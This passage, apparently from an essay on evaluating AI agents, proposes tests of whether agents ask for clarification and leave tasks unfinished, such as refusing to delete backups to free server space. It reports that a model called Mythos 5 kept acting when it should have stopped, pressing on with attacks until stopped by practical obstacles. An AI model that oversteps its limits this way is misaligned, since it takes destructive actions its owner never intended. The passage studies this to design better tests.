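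A receiver could also ask the sender for clarification. Shattuck's officers lost credit for waiting for more information, but most AI senders can answer within seconds, so an agent that asks before deleting backups has done well. The test should therefore have one version in which the receiver can ask and another in which it can't. It should also score whether each question was necessary, because a receiver that asked about everything would be safe, but the sender might as well do the work itself. Holder points out that a robot has to recognise that it needs to ask and work out what is unclear.

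AI agents may also differ from human subordinates in their typical mistakes. Some of Shattuck's officers failed to act, whereas Mythos 5 kept acting when it should have stopped. When it did give up an attack, the main reason in its written reasoning was usually a practical obstacle. Tests for AI agents therefore need some events where the right response is to leave the task unfinished. For example, if the only way to make room on the new server were to delete the backups, a receiver that had understood the owner would leave the records where they were and report that it had failed.
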